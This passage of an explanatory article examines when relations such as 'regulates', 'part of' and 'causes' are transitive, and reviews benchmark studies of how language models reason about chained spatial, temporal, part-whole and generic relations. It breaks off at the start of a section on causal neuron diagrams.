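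C = percentage change in flux / percentage change in the enzyme's activity.

If C is 0.05, making the enzyme 10% more active raises the flux by about 0.05 × 10% = 0.5%.

Values this low are not unusual in long pathways. In an unbranched pathway the coefficients of all the enzymes add up to 1, so with 20 enzymes they average 0.05. In a simple model of such a pathway, each enzyme is a resistance of 1, so the total is 20 and the flux is proportional to 1/20. Making one enzyme 10% more active cuts its resistance to about 0.91 and the total to 19.91, so the flux rises by a little under 0.5%. Doubling its activity raises the flux by only 2.6%. Removing the enzyme stops the pathway, so an enzyme can be essential and still have very little control over the normal flux.

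Whether the wiki's rule holds here depends on what "the rate of the step" means. Once an unbranched pathway settles, material passes through every step at the same rate, so the step with the improved enzyme also speeds up by only 0.5%. The 10% is the change in the enzyme's capacity, as measured in a test tube. If regulating a step means changing its actual rate, the rule holds in this case, because the step and the pathway change together. The rule can fail if regulating means changing the enzyme's capacity, because a more active enzyme later in the pathway does not change the settled flux at all when the first step feeds in material at a fixed rate.

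The definition of "regulates" sets no minimum effect size, so a change of 0.5% counts. But a researcher who searches for regulators of a pathway may be disappointed to get a list of proteins with effects that small.

A weaker conclusion avoids most of these problems. *Pull requests*, a GitHub list of proposed changes to the Relations Ontology, includes a November 2023 proposal for the relation "causally upstream of or within". It would add the rule that if p is causally upstream of or within q, and q is part of r, then p is causally upstream of or within r. The rule follows from the 2024 definitions. The relation requires a causal link between p and q, or between parts of them, and requires p to end no later than q. If q is part of r, the link also reaches a part of r, and q ends no later than r, so p does too. The definition allows p to be part of r, so the signalling cascade is no exception.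 The conclusion does not specify how much p changes r, or in which direction.

### Discovery or convention?

These rules can seem like mere convention. The wiki's table left the relation between a regulator's regulator and the final process unnamed, while the Relations Ontology counts it as regulation, though the biology of blood vessels had not changed. Definitions also differ between ontologies. ZB MED's *All properties in ICDO* lists regulates under the same identifier as the Relations Ontology, but its definition begins with whether one process starts or stops another, or changes how often it starts or stops.

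Once a definition is fixed, though, people can discover whether a rule fits it. The signalling cascade is a counterexample to the wiki's rule under the 2024 definition, whatever the editors decide. Transitivity also has exceptions under that definition. Suppose r runs at full speed whenever q is above 50 units, and p lowers q from 100 to 80. Then p regulates q, and q can regulate r by falling below 50, but p does not affect r because q stays above 50. This resembles the dog bite, which changed how the man pressed the button but not whether the bomb exploded.

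The builders may have judged such exceptions rare enough to accept for the useful conclusions that transitivity allows, but a program can now derive links that nobody has examined. GO Wiki's *Negatively regulates* tells curators to use that relation only when they understand the mechanism that connects the two processes. A curator may understand how A affects B and how B affects C without having considered what A does to C. If the curator then finds that A does not regulate C, the ontology has no way to record an exception to a transitive relation, so the curator has to withdraw one of the two original links or replace it with a weaker one.

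## What do exhaustive tests of relation composition show about language models?

Whether a regulator of a regulator is also a regulator depends partly on how an ontology's builders define "regulates". For regions of space and intervals of time, researchers have defined small sets of relations that avoid this ambiguity. If we know how A relates to B and how B relates to C, the definitions determine which relations are possible between A and C. A composition table lists the possible relations for every such pair. Asking a language model about every cell in the table is a good test because each question has a known answer, and many of the answers include more than one possible relation.

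Researchers call such a set, together with its rules, a calculus. Exactly one of its base relations holds between any two things, just as exactly one of "earlier than", "simultaneous with" and "later than" holds between two moments. Li and colleagues explain that, in a table that fits its subject, the cell for R followed by S contains a relation T if and only if there are three regions a, b and c such that R holds between a and b, S between b and c, and T between a and c. The cell therefore lists exactly the relations that can hold between a and c, given R and S.

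### Two calculi for regions

The Region Connection Calculus describes how two regions can lie relative to each other. RCC-5 has five base relations, and RCC-8 has eight because it also accounts for whether the regions' boundaries touch.

| RCC-5 | RCC-8 | Meaning for regions x and y |
|---|---|---|
| discrete | disconnected | x and y do not touch |
| discrete | externally connected | x and y touch but share no interior |
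| partially overlapping | partially overlapping | they share some area, and neither is part of the other |
| proper part | tangential proper part | x lies within y and touches y's boundary |
| proper part | non-tangential proper part | x lies within y and does not touch y's boundary |
| equal | equal | x and y coincide |

The remaining relations are the inverses, in which y is the part and x the whole.

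Suppose that a park is a proper part of a district, and the district partially overlaps a flood zone. The park may lie outside the flood zone, straddle its edge, or lie entirely inside it. The other two RCC-5 relations are impossible. If the park coincided with the flood zone or contained it, the whole zone would lie inside the district, but part of the zone lies outside. The cell for "proper part" followed by "partially overlapping" therefore contains three relations: discrete, partially overlapping and proper part.

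Someone who answers only that the park partly overlaps the flood zone over-infers, because the premises also allow the park to lie entirely outside or entirely inside the zone. Answering that any of the five relations could hold is under-inference, because the premises exclude two of them.

Both answers are wrong under strict scoring. The Jaccard index, a more lenient measure, divides the number of relations in both the answer and the correct cell by the number in either. For this cell, "partially overlapping" alone scores 1/3 and "anything" scores 3/5, so the lenient measure favors under-inference.

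### Nine composition tables and 32 models

In *QSTRBench*, Cohn and Blackwell (2026) tested 32 language models on every cell of nine composition tables. Each of these 1,602 questions gave the relations between x and y and between y and z, and the model had to list all the possible relations between x and z. The other 204 of the 1,806 questions were split evenly between converses, such as how y relates to x if x is north of y, and conceptual neighbours, the relations that could come next if the two things gradually moved or changed shape.

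The standard prompts defined every base relation in words and included instructions to name all the possible relations when there were several. An answer counted as correct only if it listed exactly the right relations. Cohn and Blackwell had used the Jaccard index in earlier work but came to think it too generous, since a conventional reasoning program would get every question right. With eight base relations there are 255 possible answers, so a random guess would be right about 0.4% of the time.

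GPT-5.2, set to high reasoning effort, did best, answering 1,659, 1,666 and 1,663 questions correctly in three runs, or about 92%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had released two years earlier, scored 6%. GPT-5.1 scored only 22%, although it came out between GPT-5, which scored 90%, and GPT-5.2, which scored 89% at its default setting. GPT-5.1 produced an average of 24 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question, against 4,149 for GPT-5 and 1,845 for GPT-5.2, so it was doing almost no reasoning before it answered.

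| Calculus | What it relates | Base relations | Questions | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Algebra | moments | 3 | 15 | all correct, about half the models |
| RCC-5 | regions | 5 | 35 | all correct, o3 only |
| Cardinal Direction Calculus | points, by compass direction | 9 | 99 | all correct, three models |
| STAR | points, by numbered direction | 9 | 99 | all correct, GPT-5.2 only |
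| Allen's Interval Algebra | stretches of time | 13 | 195 | 99%, GPT-5.2 |
| INDU | stretches of time and their lengths | 25 | 675 | 98%, GPT-5.2 |
| Nine-intersection model | regions, by interior, boundary and exterior | 8 | 80 | 95%, GPT-5.2 |
| RCC-8 | regions | 8 | 80 | 94%, GPT-5 |
| RCC-22 | regions that may have hollows | 22 | 528 | 79%, Grok 4 |

INDU and RCC-22 supply 1,109 of the 1,602 composition questions, so a model's overall score mostly reflects its performance on those two. A calculus with more relations is not always harder. Although INDU has more relations than RCC-22, models did better on it, possibly because less has been published about RCC-22.

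GPT-5.2 at high effort makes almost no composition errors outside RCC-22. In its three runs on the interval algebra, INDU, RCC-8, the nine-intersection model and the three calculi of points, it gave 3,279 composition answers, of which 13 were wrong. Most of its mistakes in these calculi concerned conceptual neighbours, which have little to do with chaining.

### Omitted and added possibilities

Cohn and Blackwell also counted how many relations each model omitted from the correct cells and how many it added. Omitting a relation makes an answer too strong, because the model has ruled out something that could be true, while adding one makes it too weak. In the park example, the over-inferring answer omits two relations and adds none, and the under-inferring answer adds two and omits none.

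The correct cells contain 7,844 relations altogether, an average of 4.9 per question. These are the figures for composition, averaged over the runs where there was more than one:

| Model | Correct relations named | Omitted | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,733 | 6,111 | 1,061 |
| Grok 4 | 7,513 | 331 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2, default effort | 7,692 | 152 | 493 |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 7,706 | 138 | 245 |

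Counting GPT-5.2's two settings as separate models, 28 of 33 models omitted more relations than they added. Of the six most accurate, all except Grok 4 added more than they omitted. Weaker models' answers thus tended to claim too much, while the few errors of most of the strongest models tended to leave too much open.

GPT-4o named about 2,800 relations in all, an average of 1.7 per question, while the correct answers averaged nearly five. More than a third of the relations it named were wrong. A model is over-inferring when it names only one or two relations but five are possible, and GPT-4o must have done this often.

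The totals don't show how often this happens, because they don't show how the errors are distributed within individual answers. When asked how x relates to z if x is a proper part of y and y is a proper part of z, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "discrete", "partially overlapping" or "equal". The correct answer is "proper part", so the response adds three relations and omits one. It therefore raises both counts, even though it is neither stronger nor weaker than the correct answer.

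A few bad answers can also outweigh many good ones. In RCC-22, a model that answers "anything" when only one relation is possible adds 21 incorrect relations. Since GPT-5.2 at high effort made few composition errors elsewhere, most of its 245 additions must come from RCC-22. Its tendency to allow too many relations may therefore be specific to this one obscure calculus.

Some omissions involve no inference. Kimi K2 gave no valid relation for seven of the 99 STAR questions, once after a long attempt at trigonometry that stopped unfinished. Several models used relation names that do not exist, such as an INDU relation in which one interval happens during another but lasts longer. An answer with no valid relation omits every relation in the correct cell, but the model has not drawn too strong a conclusion.

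Measuring over-inference properly would require sorting the wrong answers into those that only omit valid relations, those that only add invalid ones, those that do both and those that contain nothing valid. Cohn and Blackwell have released every prompt and response, so anyone can do this without rerunning the models.

### One relation followed by itself

The cells that bear most directly on transitivity are those on the diagonal of the table, where a relation follows itself. A relation is transitive if its diagonal cell contains that relation and nothing else. In RCC-8 the diagonal looks like this:

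| Relation, followed by itself | Possible results | Transitive? |
|---|---|---|
| equal | equal | yes |
| non-tangential proper part | non-tangential proper part | yes |
| tangential proper part | tangential or non-tangential proper part | no |
| externally connected | any except non-tangential proper part and its inverse | no |
| partially overlapping | any of the eight | no |
| disconnected | any of the eight | no |

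The two inverse relations behave like the parthood relations they reverse.

Tangential parthood is a restricted form of parthood whose added condition, touching the boundary, relates the part to the whole, just as a door handle's function relates it to the door. Suppose a ticket hall takes up the east end of a station and a kiosk stands against the hall's west wall. The kiosk touches the hall's boundary and the hall touches the station's boundary, but the kiosk is in the middle of the station and doesn't touch the station's boundary. If it stood against the hall's east wall, it would touch both boundaries. A model that gives "tangential proper part" as the only possible relation between the kiosk and the station has treated a non-transitive relation as transitive.

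Some models made the opposite mistake and missed real transitivity. Kimi K2 got 14 of the 15 Point Algebra questions right. It missed the one where x is later than y and y is later than z, answering that x could be earlier than, simultaneous with or later than z. For a proper part of a proper part, GPT-4o answered "proper part" or "equal", and Gemini 2.5 Flash added "discrete" and "partially overlapping". Four models, including GPT-4o, did not conclude that x is due north of z if x is due north of y and y is due north of z. These are only a few answers, but they involve some of the simplest chains.

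For over-applied transitivity, the clearest evidence is older. Cohn and Blackwell (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason about the Region Connection Calculus?*, tested six models on RCC-8, leaving out equality, and repeated each question 30 times. When GPT-3.5 had to say what follows if x is disconnected from y and y is disconnected from z, its commonest answer was that x is disconnected from z. All eight relations are possible here. Spain does not touch Japan and Japan does not touch Portugal, but Spain and Portugal share a border. (People who have to choose a single arrangement also tend to favour one in which the regions are apart.)

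When tangential parthood was composed with itself, GPT-3.5's most common answer left out "non-tangential proper part", so the model carried the contact with the boundary over to the larger whole. The answer also included "equal", which is impossible here, so over-applied transitivity does not fully explain the error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's most common answer was correct.

By the time of QSTRBench, the best models no longer made this mistake. In three runs through RCC-8, GPT-5 gave one wrong composition answer, for a different pair of relations, so it handled tangential parthood correctly every time. GPT-5.2 at high effort also gave one wrong composition answer in RCC-8, so at most one of its 24 answers on the diagonal was wrong. In the nine-intersection model, where the equivalent of tangential parthood is called "covered by", GPT-5.2 got the diagonal right in all three runs.

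Allen's Interval Algebra also has relations that a model could wrongly treat as transitive. Two intervals "meet" if the first ends exactly when the second begins. If x meets y and y meets z, then x ends before z begins, so "meets" is intransitive in the strict sense. If x overlaps y and y overlaps z, x may overlap z, meet it or end before it starts. GPT-5.2 at high effort got one of its 507 composition answers in this calculus wrong, so it treated these relations as transitive at most once.

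These are good results under favourable conditions. The model gets an exact definition of each relation and has to list the possibilities, which encourages a search for exceptions. A doctor who asks whether an operation on the finger was an operation on the hand gives no definitions and does not ask for a list. The tests show that strong models can distinguish a non-transitive relation from a transitive one when the question spells out the difference. Tests in ordinary language are needed to find out whether they also do so when the question does not.

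### Changing the names

Research papers on RCC-8 include its composition table, so a model might have memorized the answers. To check this, Cohn and Blackwell created an extended benchmark of 14,372 questions that varied the names and descriptions of the relations. Because of the cost, they tested only one model on it, OpenAI's o1 from December 2024.

One version of the test replaced the relation names with invented words and did not name the calculus in the prompt. A program generated the words from letter patterns in *Pride and Prejudice*, so that "tangential proper part" became "mustide" and "disconnected" became "asharge". Across the calculi, these changes generally made little difference to accuracy. On RCC-22, the invented words gave the best results, perhaps because they forced the model to use the definitions instead of imperfectly recalled papers.

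In another version, Cohn and Blackwell kept the RCC-8 abbreviations but swapped their definitions. "EC" normally stands for "externally connected", but here it meant that two regions coincide. EC followed by EC should then give only EC, whereas a model reciting the published table would list six relations. o1 scored 80%. When they removed the definitions and left only the name of the calculus and the abbreviations, o1 scored 81%. The model could therefore draw on its training when the prompt contained no definitions, and override that training when the prompt's definitions conflicted with it.

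The relations' names affected which chains o1 got wrong, though hardly how many. Its answers differed noticeably depending on whether the relations had English names, abbreviations or invented names. Chance alone probably doesn't explain this, because switching between "R(x,y)" and "x R y" made little difference to its answers.

The experiment does not rule out that the word "part" leads models to over-apply transitivity, because it did not remove that word. The prompt with invented names still defined "mustide" to mean that the boundaries of x and y intersect, that x and y do not coincide, and that "x is a part of y". A model that tends to treat any relation described with "part" as transitive would have had the same cue in every version that used verbal definitions.

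In one version of the test, Cohn and Blackwell drew each relation as a row of characters, with X for space that only x occupies, Y for space that only y occupies and B for space that both occupy, so "YBBY" shows x inside y. With these diagrams and invented names, o1's accuracy on RCC-8 fell to 53%. They take this as evidence that the model relied on its training data and had trouble with diagrams.

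The diagrams may also have misled the model, because they show regions as unbroken segments of a line. If two segments both touch a third from outside, they lie either on opposite sides of it, where they are apart, or on the same side, where one contains the other or they coincide. They cannot touch each other externally or partly overlap, but regions of a plane can do either, so the correct cell includes both relations. A model that reasoned faithfully from the diagrams would have omitted these two relations and been marked wrong. The fall in accuracy is therefore weak evidence about whether the word "part" matters.

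### Tests of newer models

The newest model in QSTRBench dates from December 2025. Two later studies use Allen's Interval Algebra, but neither covers a whole composition table.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs*, generated 1,200 problems in which a model has to combine several stated relations between events to find an unstated one. They tested eight reasoning models, meaning models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. A formula sets the difficulty of each problem:

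difficulty = (number of events)^1.75 × average weight of the stated relations.

The relation "equals" has a weight of 0.8, "before" has a weight of 1 and "overlaps" has a weight of 2. Three events joined by two relations of average weight (about 1.46) have a difficulty of 10, and ten events have a difficulty of about 82. Accuracy fell almost linearly as difficulty rose (correlation about −0.96).

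Zhou and colleagues also checked each step of the models' written reasoning against the relations that follow from the premises. Mid-sized models reached the right answer through invalid steps about 28% of the time, and in smaller ones valid steps sometimes led to a wrong final answer. These figures do not distinguish invalid steps that were too strong from those that were too weak. They are still a reason for caution about tests that score only final answers, such as QSTRBench, because a model that wrongly assumes a relation is transitive will still answer correctly whenever the relation happens to hold in that case.

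*Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on 360 short English stories rather than on stated relations. For each story, the models received a list of events and had to fill in a grid with the relation between every pair. DeepSeek did best, with 45% of pairs correct. Always answering "before" would have scored 61%, because most pairs in the stories have that relation.

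Much of the shortfall came from formatting errors rather than errors in reasoning about time. The models often wrote rows with one symbol too many or too few, and the scoring program discarded the whole row. Of the pairs that the program could read, DeepSeek got about 75% right. The models hardly ever recognized overlapping events, and they did worst on flashbacks. Sakhawat and colleagues found that most errors were not failures of composition, so a model can apparently misread a story and still chain its misreadings correctly. Replacing each model's answers with a consistent timeline that kept as many of them as possible barely changed accuracy.

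The study's human annotations also contain a clear example of over-applied transitivity. Sakhawat and colleagues wrote the stories and annotated every pair of events themselves, and in 32 of the 360 stories their annotations are logically impossible. In each of the 640 faulty triples they list, the same relation links A to B, B to C and A to C, although the algebra requires A to be before C. That relation must be "meets", because only "before" and "meets" of the thirteen relations give exactly "before" when composed with themselves, and a triple that used "before" throughout would be correct. In effect, the annotators recorded that if breakfast runs right up to a meeting and the meeting runs right up to lunch, then breakfast runs right up to lunch. They kept these annotations as the answer key, so a model that correctly answered "before" was marked wrong.

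## Do language models overextend inferences about parts and kinds?

Few researchers have directly tested whether language models treat "part of" as transitive in ordinary language. *Dialectical language model evaluation* (2023) reports conversations in which a model had to say how the first and last items in a short spatial chain were related. Told that u is in v and v is in w, the model answered that the relation between u and w depended on the context, which is under-inference. When the chain used "contains" instead of "in", the model correctly concluded that the innermost item is within the outermost. The transitive conclusion holds in all these chains, so the conversations could not have revealed over-inference.

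One reason for the gap is that researchers often count only a model's failure to draw a transitive inference as an error. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, illustrates poor transitivity with a model that said a sparrow is a bird and a bird has feet, but denied that a sparrow has feet. In one experimental setting of *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), every training and test example of transitivity is a chain that holds, so a model that accepted every conclusion would get a perfect score.

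Most of the evidence therefore comes from related questions, such as whether a model can tell a part-whole statement from its reverse, or whether it allows for exceptions to a general rule.

### Is the car part of the wheel?

Parthood is asymmetric, so if a wheel is part of a car, the car is not part of the wheel. In *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, Proietti and Lenci (2025) tested whether language models capture this asymmetry. They also discuss transitivity, including a case where it fails: a branch is part of a tree and a tree is part of a forest, but a branch is not part of a forest. They leave transitivity to future work because of its "peculiar and unclear theoretical status".

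The part-whole pairs came from two sources. In an earlier study, 725 people listed the features of everyday things, which yielded 998 parts of 424 objects. ConceptNet, a large network of commonsense facts, supplied another 1,026 parts of 576 objects, many of them more technical. The models were GPT-4 and two 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, one of them tuned for conversation.

In the prompting test, Proietti and Lenci asked models questions such as "Is the wheel a part of the car?" and, if the answer was correct, asked the reversed question. They counted a pair as correct only if the model got both right, and they repeated the test with statements to mark as true or false. The models mostly did well on the original questions but much worse once the reversed ones counted too. GPT-4 got 69% of the ConceptNet pairs right with questions and 66% with statements. The Llama models scored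 around chance or far below it.

The models were much better at naming parts. GPT-4 listed 11,627 parts of 847 objects, and a manual check of about 4,000 found 97.5% correct. But when Proietti and Lenci turned that list into questions, GPT-4 got both directions right for only 81% of the pairs, and for 75% when they used statements instead. The conversational Llama model failed on most of the parts it had listed itself.

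A model's answers may not reflect everything it has learned, so Proietti and Lenci also compared the probabilities that the Llama models assigned to whole sentences. "The wheel is a part of the car" should be more probable than "The car is a part of the wheel". The correct sentence was more probable for about 75% of pairs. For random pairs, such as a zebra and a table, neither order had an advantage, as expected. Some of the errors may come from word frequency, since a sentence can be more probable just because it starts with a common word. The random pairs do not rule this out, because neither object is part of the other.

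Finally, they looked for parthood in the models' word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words where text enters and leaves the model. Subtracting the vector for "car" from the vector for "wheel" gives a difference vector. If the model encodes parthood as a single direction, the difference vectors for all pairs should point roughly the same way. For each pair, they calculated:

alignment = (average difference vector of the other pairs) · (part vector − whole vector).

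The dot stands for the dot product, which is positive when two vectors point in similar directions and near zero when their directions are unrelated. Random pairs averaged about 0 and real pairs averaged between 7.6 and 10.7, depending on the model and layer. However, 27% to 31% of the real pairs scored zero or below, and only 10% to 14% scored higher than every random pair.

The pattern was clearer within a single category. When Proietti and Lenci calculated separate directions for the parts of vehicles, mammals, buildings and birds, pairs averaged 32 to 44 along their own category's direction but only −2 to 9 along the others. So the word vectors seem to encode "part of a vehicle" and "part of a bird" separately, with little sign of a general "part of" relation.

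These results provide little evidence about chaining. The questions contain no premises to combine, and a relation can hold in only one direction without being transitive, as "direct part of" does. A model could therefore reject every reversed statement and still accept every invalid chain. The vectors represent single words outside any sentence, so they do not show what a model computes when it processes two premises about parts.

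The reversal errors give some reason to expect over-inference. A model that agrees both that a wheel is part of a car and that a car is part of a wheel may be reacting to how closely the two words are associated. Such a model would probably also agree that a cuff is part of a jacket, which is correct, and that a musician's arm is part of an orchestra, which is not. But nobody has measured this in the same three models, which date from 2023.

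### From birds to robins

Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, tested a different chain, in which a property passes from a kind to its subtypes. A typical question was "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" Because "daxable" is an invented word, the model cannot answer from what it knows about robins. In the answer key, the correct answer is "yes" if the second kind is a subtype of the first, and "no" otherwise.

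Rodriguez and colleagues paired each of 44 broad categories with its members and an equal number of non-members, which gave 4,032 pairs in all. Half of the questions therefore have the answer "no", so the test can reveal over-inference. Half of the non-members were those most similar to the category, and half were those least similar. One set of pairs used a similarity measure based on the contexts in which words appear, and another used a measure based on people's judgments of which of three objects is the odd one out.

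The four models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, answered 84% to 90% of questions correctly with the word-based pairs and 79% to 85% with the judgment-based pairs. When the question switched to another invented property, such as whether robins "have feps" after the statement "birds are daxable", the models correctly preferred "no" 83% to 98% of the time, so they were not simply answering "yes" to everything.

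Similarity accounted for many of their errors in both directions. These are the probabilities of "yes", relative to "no", that Gemma 2 9B gave after the premise that garden tools are daxable:

| Are these daxable? | Garden tool? | Similarity to garden tools | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| shovels | yes | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| hoses | yes | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| spears | no | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| ham | no | 0.13 | 0.01 |

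The spear is a false alarm, because the model leans towards "yes" for something that is not a garden tool. The hose shows how a miss could arise, since a less typical member gets a less confident "yes". Across all pairs, the rank correlation between similarity and the probability of "yes" was 0.26 to 0.42 for the word-based measure and 0.59 to 0.68 for the judgment-based one. Membership still mattered more than similarity. On average, only Llama 3 8B leaned towards "yes" for similar non-members, and only with the judgment-based pairs.

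People show a similar effect. The psychologist Steven Sloman found in 1998 that people extend a new property from birds to robins more readily than from birds to penguins, even though they agree that penguins are birds.

To find out what drives the answers, Rodriguez and colleagues intervened on the models' activations, the numbers that a model computes as it processes a prompt. They used a method that searches for a portion of the activations carrying a particular piece of information, in this case whether the second kind is a subtype of the first. Suppose that one prompt asks about birds and robins, and another about birds and orchids:

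1. Run the model on both prompts and record its activations.
2. Run the orchid prompt again, but replace the chosen portion with the values from the robin prompt.
3. Check whether the answer changes from "no" to "yes", as it should if that portion carries the subtype information.

At the best locations, mostly around the last token of the second noun, the model's answer matched the prediction in 80% to 90% of new cases. Rodriguez and colleagues then tried the same interventions on only the hard cases, which were less typical members and similar non-members. The match rate fell from 80–85% to 63–67% with the judgment-based pairs, but only from 86–90% to 81–85% with the word-based pairs. If the chosen portion had carried only subtype information, the rate should not have fallen. They concluded that the models' representations of membership and similarity are entangled.

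The clearest sign of over-inference comes from an additional test that reversed the question. Robins being daxable doesn't mean that birds are. Yet swapping the two kinds changed the answer from "yes" to "no" for only 24% of member pairs in the smallest model and 49% in the largest. Since the models had mostly answered "yes" to the original questions, they must often have extended the property from a subtype to the whole kind. This resembles the mistake of inferring "cell has_part cell nucleus" from "cell nucleus part_of cell".

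Two things weaken this evidence. The models were asked whether birds are daxable, not whether this follows from the premise, and guessing "yes" from one example can be sensible. The result also depends on the prompt, as the smallest model's figure rose from 24% to 55% with another wording and format.

The original questions also use statements without "all", such as "Birds are daxable", and many such statements have exceptions. If "daxable" works like "able to fly", "no" is a reasonable answer for penguins, but the answer key counts it as a miss.

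### Birds fly, but penguins don't

In linguistics, a generic is a sentence that makes a general claim about a kind without a word like "all" or "most". "Ducks lay eggs" is true, and drakes are ducks, but it does not follow that drakes lay eggs, since they are male. Chaining generics is therefore risky in much the same way as chaining statements about what can be part of what.

Research from 2024 suggested that models handle exceptions unreliably. Leidinger, Van Rooij and Shutova, in *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, tested whether seven models still accepted "Birds fly" after being given "Penguins don't fly". The models often responded as people do, but their judgments were unstable. According to Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, these judgments often shifted even after unrelated or supporting examples. The test can show whether a model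 treats "Birds fly" as a rule without exceptions, but not whether it would infer that penguins fly. Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2024), in *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization*, found that models overgeneralize from generics to universal claims.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured this more directly in 28 models. They asked whether a conclusion was a reasonable inference from a generic, whether it followed deductively from the generic, and whether it followed deductively once the premise began with "all". From "Birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", it is reasonable to infer that Tweety flies, but this does not follow deductively, because Tweety could be a penguin. Converting their accuracy figures gives the average share of "yes" answers:

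| Premises, with the conclusion "Tweety flies" | Reasonable inference? | Follows deductively? | Follows deductively, with "all"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds fly; Tweety is a bird | 81% | 75% | 75% |
| The same, plus "Tweety is a sparrow" | 76% | 69% | 68% |
| Birds fly; Tweety is a bird; Tweety doesn't fly | 13% | 10% | 7% |

The actual questions used many kinds and properties, including invented ones in some versions. In the first two rows, the correct answer is "no", so the middle column is a false-alarm rate. Adding "all" should have turned most answers from "no" to "yes", but it made almost no difference.

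Kirkpatrick and Sterken suggest that the models either treat generics as universal statements or fail to distinguish deductive from merely reasonable inference. Some models may also say "yes" by default, though they seldom did so when a premise directly denied the conclusion (last row). The answer key counts "yes" as correct in the final cell, presumably because contradictory premises imply everything in standard logic, but the low figure there is hardly a fault. The study has no human comparison group, so we don't know how many people would take "deductively" as strictly as the answer key requires.

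Other questions in the study don't test for over-inference, although they seem to. In the penguin problem, the premises are that birds fly, penguins don't, all penguins are birds, and Tweety is a penguin. The question is whether one can infer that Tweety doesn't fly, so a model that always answers "yes" gets it right. Such a model would get about 80% on the main score, because "yes" is correct for 12 of the 15 patterns, which makes Claude 3 Opus's 96.5% less impressive than it seems.

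In one of the patterns where the correct answer is "no", Richard Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. If Quakers are pacifists and Republicans are not, we can't conclude either that Nixon was a pacifist or that he wasn't. The Claude models mostly got this right, while results for the GPT-4 models varied widely. Having models write out their reasoning first did not generally help. Among models that scored above 75% without it, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average, and some of the written reasoning explicitly treated a generic as universal. The newest models in the study date from 2024, before models trained to reason at length became common.

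*Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING* (Allaway and McKeown, 2025) uses longer chains with an exception in the middle. In one example, cats sleep in trees, cheetahs are cats, and a "Wumox" is a cheetah, which suggests that Wumoxes sleep in trees. The model is then told that cheetahs do not sleep in trees and must classify the conclusion as more likely, less likely or unaffected. The correct answer is "less likely", because information about cheetahs, the more specific kind, takes precedence over information about cats. A model that applied the property of cats to Wumoxes despite the exception would get this wrong.

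Seven of the 12 models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, answered more than 95% of these questions correctly, while Llama 2 answered only 41% correctly. But a model could also succeed by treating "not" as a sign that the conclusion has become weaker. Allaway and McKeown found that most models answered "less likely" more often when the added information contained "not". Llama 3 was almost perfect on exceptions like the cheetah, but almost always wrong when the added information was that dogs are not cats and do not sleep in trees, which should not affect the conclusion about Wumoxes. It also failed on irrelevant information without "not", so negation is at most part of the explanation.

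The test measures over-inference only indirectly, because a model can rate a conclusion as less likely and still accept it. The design of *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over several turns of conversation, could help with the problem of negation. Some of its items cancel an earlier conclusion by stating that the object lacks the property, and others by stating only that the object is an exception to the rule. A model that only reacts to "not" should do worse with the second wording.

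Newer models seem to treat generics as more than statements about most members of a kind. Abassy and colleagues tested 12 models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash. Most of the larger ones rejected "Canadians are right-handed", as people do, although most Canadians are. All 12 rated properties like laying eggs, for ducks, as more characteristic of the kind than properties like having radios, for cars. The models' responses depended most on whether they judged a statement to be factually true. But each question concerned a single statement, so the study cannot show whether a model that accepts "Ducks lay eggs" would extend it to drakes.

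### Friends, contacts and neighbours

"Friend of" and "next to" would make good tests of over-inference, because everyone knows that these relations are not always transitive. However, tests of social reasoning often use rules that remove this difficulty. *SocialMaze* (2025) describes groups in which any two people have either a good or a bad relationship, and it stipulates that good relationships are transitive. A model would lose marks if it applied the ordinary understanding of friendship and did not infer that a friend's friend is also a friend.

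*Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (2026) uses a non-transitive "friend of" relation. Each person in a small invented group has exactly one friend and one enemy, and the model answers questions such as "Who is the friend of the enemy of Amber?" In the paper's simplified example, Amber's enemy is Dana and Dana's friend is Bryan, so the answer is Bryan. This tests whether a model can follow two links in the right order, but it is a poor test of over-inference because every question has a definite answer. For example, Amber's friend is Christina, whose friend is Amber. If a model named Christina as the friend of Amber's friend, it might have assumed that friendship is transitive, or it might have stopped after one link.

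*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) does include conclusions that the premises don't support. The model reads a list of who can contact whom and must decide whether one person can reach another through the chain. In some questions a link is missing, and the rules say that any contact not stated in the facts is impossible, so answering "yes" is a false alarm. A model that answers "yes" has invented the missing link, as it would if it accepted one of Vashishtha and colleagues' interrupted causal paths. It has not treated a non-transitive relation as transitive, because contact does pass along an unbroken chain in this puzzle.

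There is even less evidence for "next to". *SpatialChain* (2026), which tests models that take both images and text, has 314 test questions about "left of" and 327 about "right of", but only eight about "next to". Claude 4.6 got all eight right, but this is weak evidence of skill, because a model that is right only 70% of the time would also get all eight right about one time in 17. *SpatialChain* also notes that Claude 4.6 often takes shortcuts, and that a model can guess some relations from which objects usually appear together. For example, a model could guess that a lamp is next to a bed because lamps often are, regardless of what the premises imply.

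## Do language models treat causal chains as transitive?

A direct test would describe a chain in which each event causes the next but the first does not cause the last, then ask a model what caused the last event. Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025) come closest in *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*. They turned 25 diagrams of the kind philosophers use to test theories of causation into text questions.

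### Neuron diagrams in words

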